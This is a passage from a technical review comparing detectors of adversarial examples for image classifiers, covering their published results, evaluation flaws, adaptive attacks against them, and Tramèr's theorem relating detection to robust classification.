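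Bryniarski and colleagues suggest adding their technique to automated attack tools, but they discourage researchers from applying it blindly. It is only one way to avoid perturbation waste, and another defence may call for a different one. In their own tests, the orthogonal attack was stronger than the selective attack against the honeypot detector but weaker against DLA at the smaller budget, where DLA stopped 63% of orthogonal attacks and only 17% of selective ones. An evaluator who had run only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated DLA's robustness.

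## How the four compare

Feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC and DLA all did well in their designers' tests, but at least one adaptive attack has defeated each of them. The detection results in the table come from the designers' tests against attackers who ignored the detector. The last two rows give the most damaging published attack on each detector.

| | Feature squeezing | MagNet | NIC | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
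| What it reads | Predictions for the image and its simplified versions | The image, its copy and the predictions for both | Activations in every layer | Activations in the dense layers |
| Trains on adversarial examples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Needs the classifier's internals | No, only its outputs | No, only its outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Score | Largest L1 distance between predictions | Reconstruction error and Jensen-Shannon divergence | Output of a one-class support vector machine | Output of a second neural network |
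| Designers' result, MNIST | 98.2% caught, 4.0% false positives | Over 99% accuracy for nine of ten attacks | 100% caught, 2.5% to 3.8% false positives | F1 of 0.975 to 0.993 |
| Designers' result, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% caught, 4.9% false positives | Over 90% accuracy for six of ten attacks | At least 91% caught, about 4% false positives | F1 of 0.73 to 0.86 |
| Strongest published attack | Yu and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | The designers' own | Bryniarski and colleagues |
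| Result of that attack, CIFAR-10 | At most 2.1% caught at a 10% false positive rate, changes up to 0.1 per pixel | 100% success, mean L2 distance 0.45 | 97% success, mean L2 distance 2.76 | 100% success at a 5% false positive rate, changes up to 8/255 per pixel |

The bottom row doesn't show which detector is hardest to beat, because the attacks differed. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet without access to its trained autoencoders, while the other three attacks used full knowledge of the detector. The attack on NIC changed its inputs the most, but the size of the changes wasn't limited and the attack's objective was probably poor.

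### Why the designers' figures give no ranking

The designers used different metrics. Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report detection rates, and Sperl and colleagues report F1 scores. Meng and Chen report the accuracy of the whole system, which counts every image that MagNet's reformer corrects as a success.

Assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, feature squeezing's CIFAR-10 results convert to an F1 of 0.89 and DLA's average rates to 0.82. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the two teams attacked different classifiers with different mixtures of attacks. MagNet's accuracy can't be converted to F1 because it doesn't separate rejected images from corrected ones.

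Results also depend on whether failed attacks are counted. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 20 images out of 100, and the detector catches 10 of those. The detection rate is 50% if only successful attacks count, but counting all 100 altered images, as Meng and Chen did, can give 90% accuracy. Six of their ten MNIST attacks left the undefended classifier at least 72% accurate, so including failed attacks makes a large difference to MagNet's results.

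The definition of "detection rate" varies between papers. *KoALA* (2025), for example, calculates it only over images that its new detector accepted before the attack.

### The comparison in the NIC paper

Ma and colleagues compared their detector, NIC, with feature squeezing and with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID measures how fully the data fill the space around an image, and is estimated from the distances between the image's activations and those of its neighbours. Adversarial images tend to have high LID, and the detector learns to recognise them from examples. Ma and colleagues also compared NIC with MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they replaced MagNet with HGD, a denoiser designed for larger images.

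The table gives the average detection rate over the gradient-based attacks, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Worst result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 100% (3.7%) | 98% (3.8%) | 98% (7.2%) | 91%, DeepFool |
| LID | 93% (4.4%) | 90% (5.6%) | 82% (14.5%) | 84%, DeepFool |
| MagNet or HGD | 90% (5.1%) | 85% (6.4%) | 88% (9.7%) | 72%, JSMA |
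| Feature squeezing | 98% (4.0%) | 84% (4.9%) | 86% (8.3%) | 21%, fast gradient sign method |

NIC looks best here, mainly because it has no major weakness. The gap was wider for obvious changes to the picture. Feature squeezing caught only about 40% of the images that the lighting attack had brightened or darkened, while NIC caught all of them.

This table deserves less trust than it seems to. All 30 of feature squeezing's detection rates for gradient-based attacks, and all three of its false positive rates, match those Xu and colleagues had already published, apart from rounding. That would be very unlikely if Ma and colleagues had tested 100 fresh images per attack, so they probably copied the figures. If so, feature squeezing and NIC weren't tested on the same images, and perhaps not on the same classifiers.

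NIC's false positive rate of 7.2% on ImageNet is also probably too low, since the paper's main results give 13.8% for the same classifier. At 13.8%, NIC would reject more clean photographs than feature squeezing or HGD.

In their paper, Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack only against NIC. For feature squeezing, they quoted a distance from an earlier adaptive attack, so the comparison is weak evidence of which of the two better resists informed attackers.

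### Eight detectors in one review

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight detectors and four datasets. Besides feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC and LID, they tested these four:

- Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout scores.
- NSS, which checks whether an image has the pixel statistics typical of natural photographs.
- DNR, which trains extra classifiers on the network's later layers and rejects images that they label with low confidence.
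- SFAD, which adds measures of uncertainty to a similar design and also rejects images when its classifiers disagree with the original one.

The table shows average detection rates on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was 89.1% accurate. The rates include only attacks that fooled the classifier, and none of the attacks was adapted to the detector. The substitute attacks used adversarial images made on a similar network. The false positive rates come from the tests with gradient attacks.

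| Detector | Trains on adversarial examples | Gradient attacks | Query attacks | Substitute attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | No | 78.7% | 58.2% | – | 10.1% |
| LID | Yes | 67.1% | 88.8% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | No | 51.7% | 93.0% | 65.5% | 10.9% |
| NSS | Yes | 47.9% | 22.8% | 46.8% | 6.6% |
| Density and dropout | Yes | 46.3% | 33.5% | 26.0% | 3.9% |
| Feature squeezing | No | 43.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% | 5.1% |
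| DNR | No | 27.2% | 45.5% | 29.3% | 10.0% |
| MagNet | No | 10.1% | 24.5% | 13.8% | 0.8% |

The detectors were tested on the same images and attacks but at different false positive rates. NIC rejected twice as many clean images as feature squeezing and 13 times as many as MagNet, so part of its lead comes from a threshold that rejects more images. Aldahdooh and colleagues had aimed for a 5% false positive rate with MagNet on CIFAR-10 but got a lower one, and MagNet would presumably have caught more attacks at 5%. They also left out MagNet's reformer, so an image that it would have corrected counts here as a miss.

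This may explain why the two studies disagree so sharply about MagNet. In the NIC paper, MagNet caught every CIFAR-10 example from the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. In the review, it caught fewer than 1% from either method at a budget of 8/255. The NIC paper's version rejected eight times as many clean images as the review's, and Ma and colleagues may have counted corrected images as detected. Attack strength also matters, since MagNet caught all the fast gradient examples in the review once the budget reached 32/255.

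On MNIST, feature squeezing caught 94.6% of gradient attacks at a 5.3% false positive rate, and MagNet caught 78.7% at 0.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, MagNet caught 40.4% and feature squeezing 35.1%, with MagNet producing a tenth as many false positives. On Tiny ImageNet, feature squeezing caught 28.6% and MagNet 1.2%.

Aldahdooh and colleagues had a stake in their review's outcome because they designed SFAD. Three of the four also helped design NSS, according to the reference list of *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*. They report that SFAD performed best in general on MNIST, but in their table NIC (99.8%) and feature squeezing (94.6%) have higher averages against gradient attacks than SFAD (90.0%). NSS also had an advantage, because the team trained it on adversarial versions of the test images.

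### Scoring by the attack that gets through

An attacker who can try several methods needs only one of them to work. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked each image in several ways and counted it as detected only if the detector caught every version that fooled the classifier. This is a much harder test. If a detector catches each of four attacks 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it catches all four versions of only 66% of images.

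The evaluation covered five detectors, all developed by other researchers. Those that need adversarial examples for training were trained on a single attack, projected gradient descent with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The table gives the AUC and the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of attacked images.

| Detector | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, false positives | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, false positives |
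|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 90.7% | 29.3% | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| MagNet | 93.4% | 29.8% | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| LID | 85.4% | 41.1% | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 72.8% | 71.3% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Density and dropout | 51.5% | 93.9% | 53.0% | 95.2% |

On CIFAR-10, every detector would have to reject at least about two thirds of clean images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. On MNIST, MagNet has a much higher AUC than feature squeezing, although it caught fewer attacks in Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests. The AUC covers all thresholds, so a very strict one doesn't lower MagNet's score. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing has a higher AUC than MagNet but also a higher false positive rate.

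Some of the attacks used a new objective based on Gini impurity, which pushes an image towards the region where the classifier is least certain instead of deep into a wrong class. Feature squeezing was especially weak against these attacks. Its AUC on CIFAR-10, when the attacker limited the sum of the changes, was 92.8% against attacks with the usual loss but 73.5% against those based on Gini impurity.

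Its AUC against all the objectives together was 75.4%, slightly higher than the 73.5% on the Gini test, even though the combined test should be harder. Granese and colleagues explain that the two tests cover different images. The Gini test excludes an image if the Gini attack fails on it, but the combined test keeps that image if any other attack succeeds. So the treatment of failed attacks can change results even within one study.

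These attackers didn't know about the detectors either. Granese and colleagues left the full white-box test for future work, and they did not include NIC or DLA.

### What the detectors cost to run

Aldahdooh and colleagues rated detectors as low, medium or high on the training and storage they need and the delay they add. Feature squeezing needs no training and almost no storage, but it adds a moderate delay because it has to simplify the image and classify the results. MagNet's autoencoders need a moderate amount of training and storage and add a small delay. They rated NIC high on all three measures.

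Ma and colleagues found NIC's delay much less of a problem, at 9% or less on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 18% to 28% on ImageNet. Feature squeezing has to run the classifier four times on a colour image, which would take about four times as long without spare hardware to do the runs in parallel, so NIC may be faster in use. NIC's training is a more serious drawback than its delay.

Neither study rates DLA. Its alarm has only 789 hidden units, so it should add little to the running time. Most of the computation comes earlier, when the defender has to make 50,000 or 60,000 adversarial images for each attack the alarm is meant to detect.

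The four detectors also differ in what must be redone when the classifier is replaced, which comparisons usually leave out. NIC and DLA use the classifier's activations, so a new classifier needs a new detector. Feature squeezing needs only a new threshold, and MagNet can keep its autoencoders, which are trained on images alone. To avoid retraining, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps most of an activation-based detector and learns only how to translate the new network's activations for it. This worked better overall than training a detector from scratch, although the advantage shrank or disappeared when very little data was available. The evaluation used attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, but it compared the method only with its own variants and with retrained detectors.

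### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the older detectors as baselines for a new one. *KoALA* tested feature squeezing and MagNet on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. It reports that feature squeezing had low detection rates against the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and that MagNet did badly against projected gradient descent. The Carlini-Wagner result is surprising because feature squeezing caught nearly all such examples in its designers' tests, although those tests used only targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label.

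Other new work uses different baselines. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with LID and with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from each class's average, adjusted for how much activations usually vary. It reports that its method did worse than the Mahalanobis detector in the harder tests, a kind of result that papers proposing a detector rarely report. *USAD* does include an adaptive attack, but it tests batches of images, so its results can't be compared with detection rates for single images.

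As of late 2026, no published comparison appears to include all four detectors.

### Differences that hold across studies

MagNet's weakness against concentrated changes is well established. In the NIC paper, it did worst on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change only a few pixels. In Granese and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its AUC was about 80% when the attacker limited the largest change, but about 50%, no better than guessing, when the attacker limited the sum of the changes. Lu and colleagues' L1 attack had already exploited this weakness.

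Feature squeezing also consistently misses most fast gradient sign method attacks on colour images. Xu and colleagues reported a detection rate of 20.8% on CIFAR-10, and Aldahdooh and colleagues found 29.3% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. NIC had the highest average detection rate against gradient attacks in both studies that tested it, but its designers ran one of those studies and the other allowed it a generous false positive rate.

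Detectors trained on adversarial examples do well against the attacks they have seen, but they often lose this advantage when test conditions change, which a single detection rate doesn't show. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained LID and the density and dropout detector separately for each attack. On CIFAR-10, LID caught 94.4% of projected gradient descent examples with a budget of 8/255, and the density and dropout detector caught 92.3%.

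When the same attack used a substitute classifier, which differed from the original only in an extra dropout layer and its separate training, the rates fell to 2.8% and 1.9%. The rate for feature squeezing, which isn't trained on adversarial examples, rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. Granese and colleagues also found that training on one known attack gave little general advantage over training on clean images alone, except for NSS. But training on clean images doesn't guarantee success, as MagNet's and DNR's results on CIFAR-10 show.

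DLA also trains on known attacks, and its alarms did badly on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini-Wagner attack when that attack was not in their training data. Nobody seems to have tested whether DLA also fails when the attacker uses a substitute classifier. All three of the larger comparisons leave it out, though only one of them, the NIC paper, came out before DLA. DLA's designers compared it with their own later detector, DA3G, and Bryniarski and colleagues attacked DLA alongside three other detectors, none of which was feature squeezing, MagNet or NIC.

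## Why detection is about as hard as robust classification

Attacks can expose a weak detector but cannot prove that one is robust, however many fail. Tramèr's 2022 paper gives a way to judge claims about a detector without attacking it. It proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that withstands every change up to ε/2. Researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so claims about a detector deserve suspicion if they imply a far more robust classifier.

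"Withstands" means that the system labels the clean image correctly and never releases a wrong label for any perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy with detection uses the same criterion.

### Building a classifier from a detector

The classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detect-then-reject system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
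3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the system withstands changes of up to 8/255 to a photograph of a cat, and an attacker alters the photograph by at most 4/255. If the system accepts the altered version, the label must be "cat", because 4/255 is within the 8/255 limit. If the system rejects it, the search is sure to find an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts the original, which is within 4/255 of the altered version.

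The search may find a different accepted image x′ first. That image is at most 4/255 from the altered version, which is at most 4/255 from the original x. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within 8/255 of the original, and the system must label it "cat" because it accepted it. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every image on which the detector was robust. It also loses no accuracy on clean images, since it returns the system's label whenever the system accepts.

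The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message, as when 010 becomes 000. In Tramèr's construction, the clean image corresponds to the valid message, the attack to the noise, and the search for an accepted image to the correction.

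### The converse, and what it costs

The theorem also works in reverse, so a defender can turn a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input for an image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

Suppose an attacker changes the cat photograph by ε and the detector accepts the changed image as "dog". Then the classifier labels every image within ε/2 of the changed image "dog". But the image halfway between the original and the changed image is also within ε/2 of the original, so a robust classifier must label it "cat". The classifier can't give the halfway image both labels, so the detector can't have accepted the changed image as "dog".

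Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point always exists under the L2 and L-infinity distances, but may not when distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, any image between them differs from one of the two in at least two pixels, which is more than half of three.

Unlike the first construction, this one reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 robust classifiers from a public leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of strong attacks limited to 8/255. A detector built from it would have the same 75.28% accuracy against changes of up to 16/255. But it would also reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly, about 18% of all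 clean images, because the classifier gives a different label to some image within 8/255 of each one.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) tried a practical version of this detector, starting from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels (adversarial training). The classifier's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.8%. Rejecting images close to a boundary between classes raised this to 63.4% against an attack designed to get past the rejection rule. However, another table in the paper gives only 45.8% for what seems to be the same kind of model under the same attack, which would mean rejection hardly helped. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

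### What "inefficient" means

Both constructions rely on a search that nobody knows how to do reliably. For a CIFAR-10 image stored in the usual 8-bit format, a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each of 3,072 numbers, or up to about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. Gradients can guide the search, as they do in attacks on detectors, but it can still miss an accepted image when one exists.

The theorem implies that a good detector would give us a specific robust classifier, slow to run but needing no more training data than the detector did. This doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible or even unlikely, since people recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty, and so robust classification must be possible somehow.

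Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are more likely to be limited by data than by computing time. If so, a slow classifier that beat the best fast ones would be surprising. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues also proved, for an artificial task, that greater robustness requires more training examples however much computation is available. Nobody has found a way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation at inference, though Tramèr acknowledges that whether this is possible remains an open question.

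If the argument about data is right, then when a detector is claimed to be very robust, either it implies a breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a mathematical proof is wrong: the method seems to yield something much stronger than the authors claim, and they never discuss it.

The first construction also extends many known limits on classifiers to detectors. If every classifier with 95% clean accuracy on some task must fail on at least half of all inputs when an attacker can make changes up to ε, then every detector with that clean accuracy must fail on at least half when the attacker can make changes up to 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 instead of 2ε, but ε/2 doesn't follow from the theorem.) Limits that depend on computing time don't carry over, because the classifier built from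 a good detector would be slow.

### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. The CIFAR-10 results for one of them, by Miller, Wang and Kesidis, amount to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, whereas the best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

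Seven of the detectors were mentioned earlier: NIC, feature squeezing, the LID detector, and those of Grosse, Feinman, Yu, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. The other seven are by Miller, Raghuram, Yin, Roth, Lee, Li and Jha, each with colleagues. MagNet and DLA are not among the fourteen. The last column of the table shows the same test with Bunzel's figures.

| Detector | Dataset and distance | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2, at least | Best classifier at ε/2, as of Tramèr's survey | Implied accuracy judged by Bunzel's figures |
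|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST, L-infinity | 0.5 | 98% | 94% | No figures |
| LID | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% | No figures |
| Raghuram | MNIST, L2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% | No figures |
| Yin | CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Unsettled |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Unsettled |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Unsettled |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Unsettled |
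| NIC | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Still too high |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Still plausible |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Still too high |
| Li | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Still too high |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% | Unsettled |
| NIC | ImageNet, L-infinity | 2/255 | 68% | 55% | Probably plausible now |
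| Jha | ImageNet, L-infinity | 2/255 | 30% | 55% | Still plausible |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Still too high |
| Yu | ImageNet, L-infinity | 26/255 | 7% | 5% | Unsettled |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The exceptions were those of Roth and Jha.

Raghuram and colleagues tested against adaptive attacks, but their results show that an adaptive test can still be too weak. Their MNIST budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should reject.

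When a paper didn't report robust accuracy with detection, Tramèr used a lower bound: 100% minus the detector's two error rates and the classifier's error rate. This treats the fixed attacks each paper tested as the worst possible, which not every designer claimed. Xu and colleagues, for example, did not claim it for feature squeezing. For such papers, the table shows how much more a reader would have to believe to trust the detector against all attacks.

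The 96% for NIC on CIFAR-10 is probably too high, even if its designers' results are taken at face value. NIC's false positive rate there was 3.8% or 4.2%, which accounts for the missing 4% before counting any of the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier was about as accurate as the one in the feature squeezing tests (94.84%), the implied accuracy would be about 91%, still above the best classifier's 85%.

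### The same test in 2026

Bunzel gives results at only a few budgets, and seldom at exactly half the distance that a detector claimed. A classifier's accuracy under attack can't rise as the budget grows or exceed its accuracy on clean images, which helps to estimate the missing results.

Several of the implied accuracies are higher than existing robust classifiers reach. The detectors of Lee and Li imply accuracies of 81% and 80% at budgets of 10/255 and 13/255, but the best classifier reaches only 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255. NIC's 96% at 2/255 is also too high, since none of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers exceeds about 95.7% even on clean images. The lower estimate of 91% may or may not be achievable.

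On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 64%, which is too low to support the 76% at 5/255 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies. The 64% comes from Bunzel's chart captions and may be unreliable, because the captions for CIFAR-10 contradict the text.

The verdict on NIC's ImageNet results, which imply 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, probably changes. The ten most robust ImageNet classifiers average 77.9% on clean images. A classifier with about that clean accuracy and 64% at 4/255 would fall below 68% at 1/255 only if most of its loss came in the first quarter of the perturbation budget, which is unlikely. Classifiers have improved since NIC was published in 2019, so its ImageNet result no longer implies anything remarkable. The result could still be wrong, and NIC still fails the test on CIFAR-10 if the 96% figure is right.

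For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Bunzel reports results only at a distance of 0.5, where 20 robust classifiers average 76.4% accuracy. Miller and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at nearly three times that distance, which still looks much too high. The gaps between implied and achieved accuracy were smaller for Feinman's detector, feature squeezing and Yu's detector, so newer classifiers may well have closed them. Bunzel covers leaderboard models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may exist.

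### Detectors with a guarantee

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change within the budget can succeed. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, point out that a certified classifier can also serve as a detector. The defender tries to prove that the label stays the same everywhere near an input, and rejects the input if the proof fails. This catches every adversarial example within the budget, but it also flags some clean images, including some that are safe but that the method can't prove safe.

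Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained a classifier and a detector together by adding an "abstain" class. They used interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget and works out, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output can take. The network passes for an image with true class y if, for every wrong class k,

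min over allowed changes of max( z_y − z_k , z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

where z stands for the logits and a for the abstain class. In words, either the true class or the abstain class must always score at least as high as the wrong one.

Tramèr compared their results with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, tested at half the budget on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
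|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

If both fields are equally advanced, the theorem predicts that the two columns should be about equal, and the columns do roughly match. The certified detector has the advantage of running efficiently. Tramèr warns that the comparison means less for certified defences, because with unlimited computing time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. It would therefore not be very surprising if a slow classifier had a better certificate than today's best.

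These guarantees come with much lower accuracy on clean images. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' system gets 44.4% of them right when trained for the smaller budget and 33.6% when trained for the larger, while ordinary classifiers exceed 90% on the same dataset.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) added several abstain classes instead of one. At first the extra classes helped little, because several learned to catch the same adversarial examples. Penalising classes that the network rarely used fixed this. With a tighter method of proof, certified accuracy rose to about 42% at 8/255 and 37% at 16/255.

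The 37% can't be robust accuracy with detection in Tramèr's sense, because that can't exceed the share of clean images labeled correctly, which is only 33.75% for the same network. Baharlouei and colleagues probably count an image as verified even if the network abstains on the clean version. By that rule, a system that rejected everything would score 100%. They describe the earlier single-class detector as using the same rule, so the 37% and 32% in the table may also be slightly too high.

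In their 2026 paper on provable detection, Kaul and colleagues report detection rates of 84% to 90% under adaptive attacks, but these rates aren't certified. They measured them against two particular attacks by an adversary who doesn't know the detector's secret bits.

### Later theory

Tramèr left open whether an efficient version of the theorem exists. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove an efficient equivalence between detection and mitigation, with no limit on how far the attacker can change an input. In their three-round protocol, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker sends inputs, and a defender responds. The defender only says whether the inputs look suspicious in defence by detection, but can also supply new answers in defence by mitigation.

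For classification, a defender who can either detect attacks or mitigate them can do both. Given a detector, the defender can mitigate attacks by returning the model's own answers together with the warning. A defender who starts with a mitigation method can compare its answers with the model's and raise a warning if they often disagree. Each input has only one right answer, so if the mitigation's answers are right, the model is wrong wherever it disagrees with them.

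This doesn't settle Tramèr's question, however, because a mitigating defender may still refuse to answer. Gluch and Goldwasser's result connects two defences that can both refuse, whereas Tramèr's theorem turns a system that can refuse into one that always answers. That conversion is harder, and it uses the computationally intensive search.

The equivalence fails for generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid outputs. Two good models often give different answers to the same question, so disagreement is no longer a sign of attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist.

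The task's questions vary in difficulty, and a valid answer to one question is itself a harder question. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it until the model gets a question it can't handle. A defender with slightly more training examples (about √K more, if the model had K) can answer that question, but no efficient detector can reliably tell that the question is an attack. Because the task is artificial, the result shows only that detection can be harder than mitigation, not that it usually is.

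*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* studies how many training examples a robust classifier with a reject option needs. Its upper bound grows exponentially with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a family of classifiers is. The bound grows only linearly if the learner is also given the unlabelled test inputs before training, a setting called transduction. Since both results are upper bounds, they don't prove that a learner without the test inputs needs exponentially many examples.

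The proof adapts Tramèr's converse, but its detector rejects inputs whose label changes within ε/3 instead of ε/2. The radius changes because training on attacked test inputs makes the classifier robust around those inputs, not around the clean originals, so the argument based on the point halfway between the two no longer works.

The practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The paper notes that this is consistent with the theorem, because it is below the 79% that the best classifier at the time achieved at 4/255. The abstract gives a higher figure, 81.6%, which would have failed this check, although the best classifiers of 2026 have probably passed that level. The comparison is loose because the classifiers behind the 79%, unlike this method, didn't see the test inputs in advance.

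### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't cover some realistic attacks because it relies on the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch is a small region, like a sticker, that the attacker can change without limit. Its size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which isn't a true distance. Placing one sticker in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right takes two permitted steps, but the combined change isn't a single sticker of twice the size. The search for an accepted image could therefore end at an image outside the detector's guarantee. The theorem leaves open whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying images correctly despite them.

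The theorem also covers every change within the budget, whether or not a real attacker would find it. A detector can fail badly by this standard and still stop attackers who don't know it exists. If its designers claim only that it stops those attackers, their result implies nothing about robust classifiers.

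## Detectors built to face an attacker who knows them

Some designers now build detectors on the assumption that the attacker will know about them. Two teams train the detector on adaptive attacks. Others have it examine a batch of images, a history of queries or a suspicious region of the picture, rather than a single whole image. Designing for an informed attacker seems to help, but the most impressive results come from tests that use attacks that look too weak or settings that leave the attacker less freedom.

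Most of the figures below come from the designers' own adaptive tests, but other teams have had some success attacking Blacklight, which detects repeated queries, and several older patch detectors. Unlike certified detectors, none of these designs comes with a proof that attacks within a given budget will fail.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

Lapid and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and apply adversarial training to the detector, regenerating the attacks as it improves. Their detector, RADAR, is a separate image network with two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". Its training objective is

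min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), adversarial) ) ]

where f is the classifier, g the detector, φ the detector's parameters and E the average over the training images. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises both losses, so that the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector calls the image benign. The defender then adjusts φ to lower the detector's loss on that image. The classifier's loss doesn't depend on φ, so it affects only which attacks the detector trains on.

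The defender first trains the detector on ordinary projected gradient descent examples, then trains it again on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with orthogonal gradient descent, the attack that defeated DLA. Lapid and colleagues tested six detectors on each dataset, with changes of up to 16/255. The table gives the range across the six detectors for the orthogonal attack.

| Dataset | AUC before | AUC after | SR@5 before | SR@5 after |
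|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 to 0.61 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 37% to 97% | 0% to 5% |
| SVHN | 0 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 96% to 99% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 97% to 100% | 0% |

With ordinary training (the "before" columns), all the detectors had a perfect AUC against projected gradient descent, but most gave nearly every image from the orthogonal attack a lower score than the clean images.

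The "after" columns are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, one detector missed no attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and its classifier was 93.4% accurate on clean images. By Tramèr's formula, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 88% at 16/255, which implies that a classifier exists with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's collection reaches 75.28%.

Attacks on the trained detectors also generally became less successful as the budget grew, with success rates of at most 5% at 16/255 but up to 17% at other budgets. This is direct evidence that the attack was too weak. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so a good attack should never do worse with it.

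The step size may have weakened the attack. The search moved pixel values by 0.03 at a time, about half the budget of 0.063, so it could make only coarse changes. The detector had been trained on coarse changes produced by this same search, and finer ones might have evaded it. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps. They interpret this as robustness, but the same pattern would appear if the search had got stuck.

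RADAR also far outperforms DLA, the honeypot detector and the sensitivity inconsistency detector in the paper's comparison. The figures for those three exactly match Bryniarski and colleagues' published results, so they come from a different team's version of the attack.

### A verifier that lets half the attacks through

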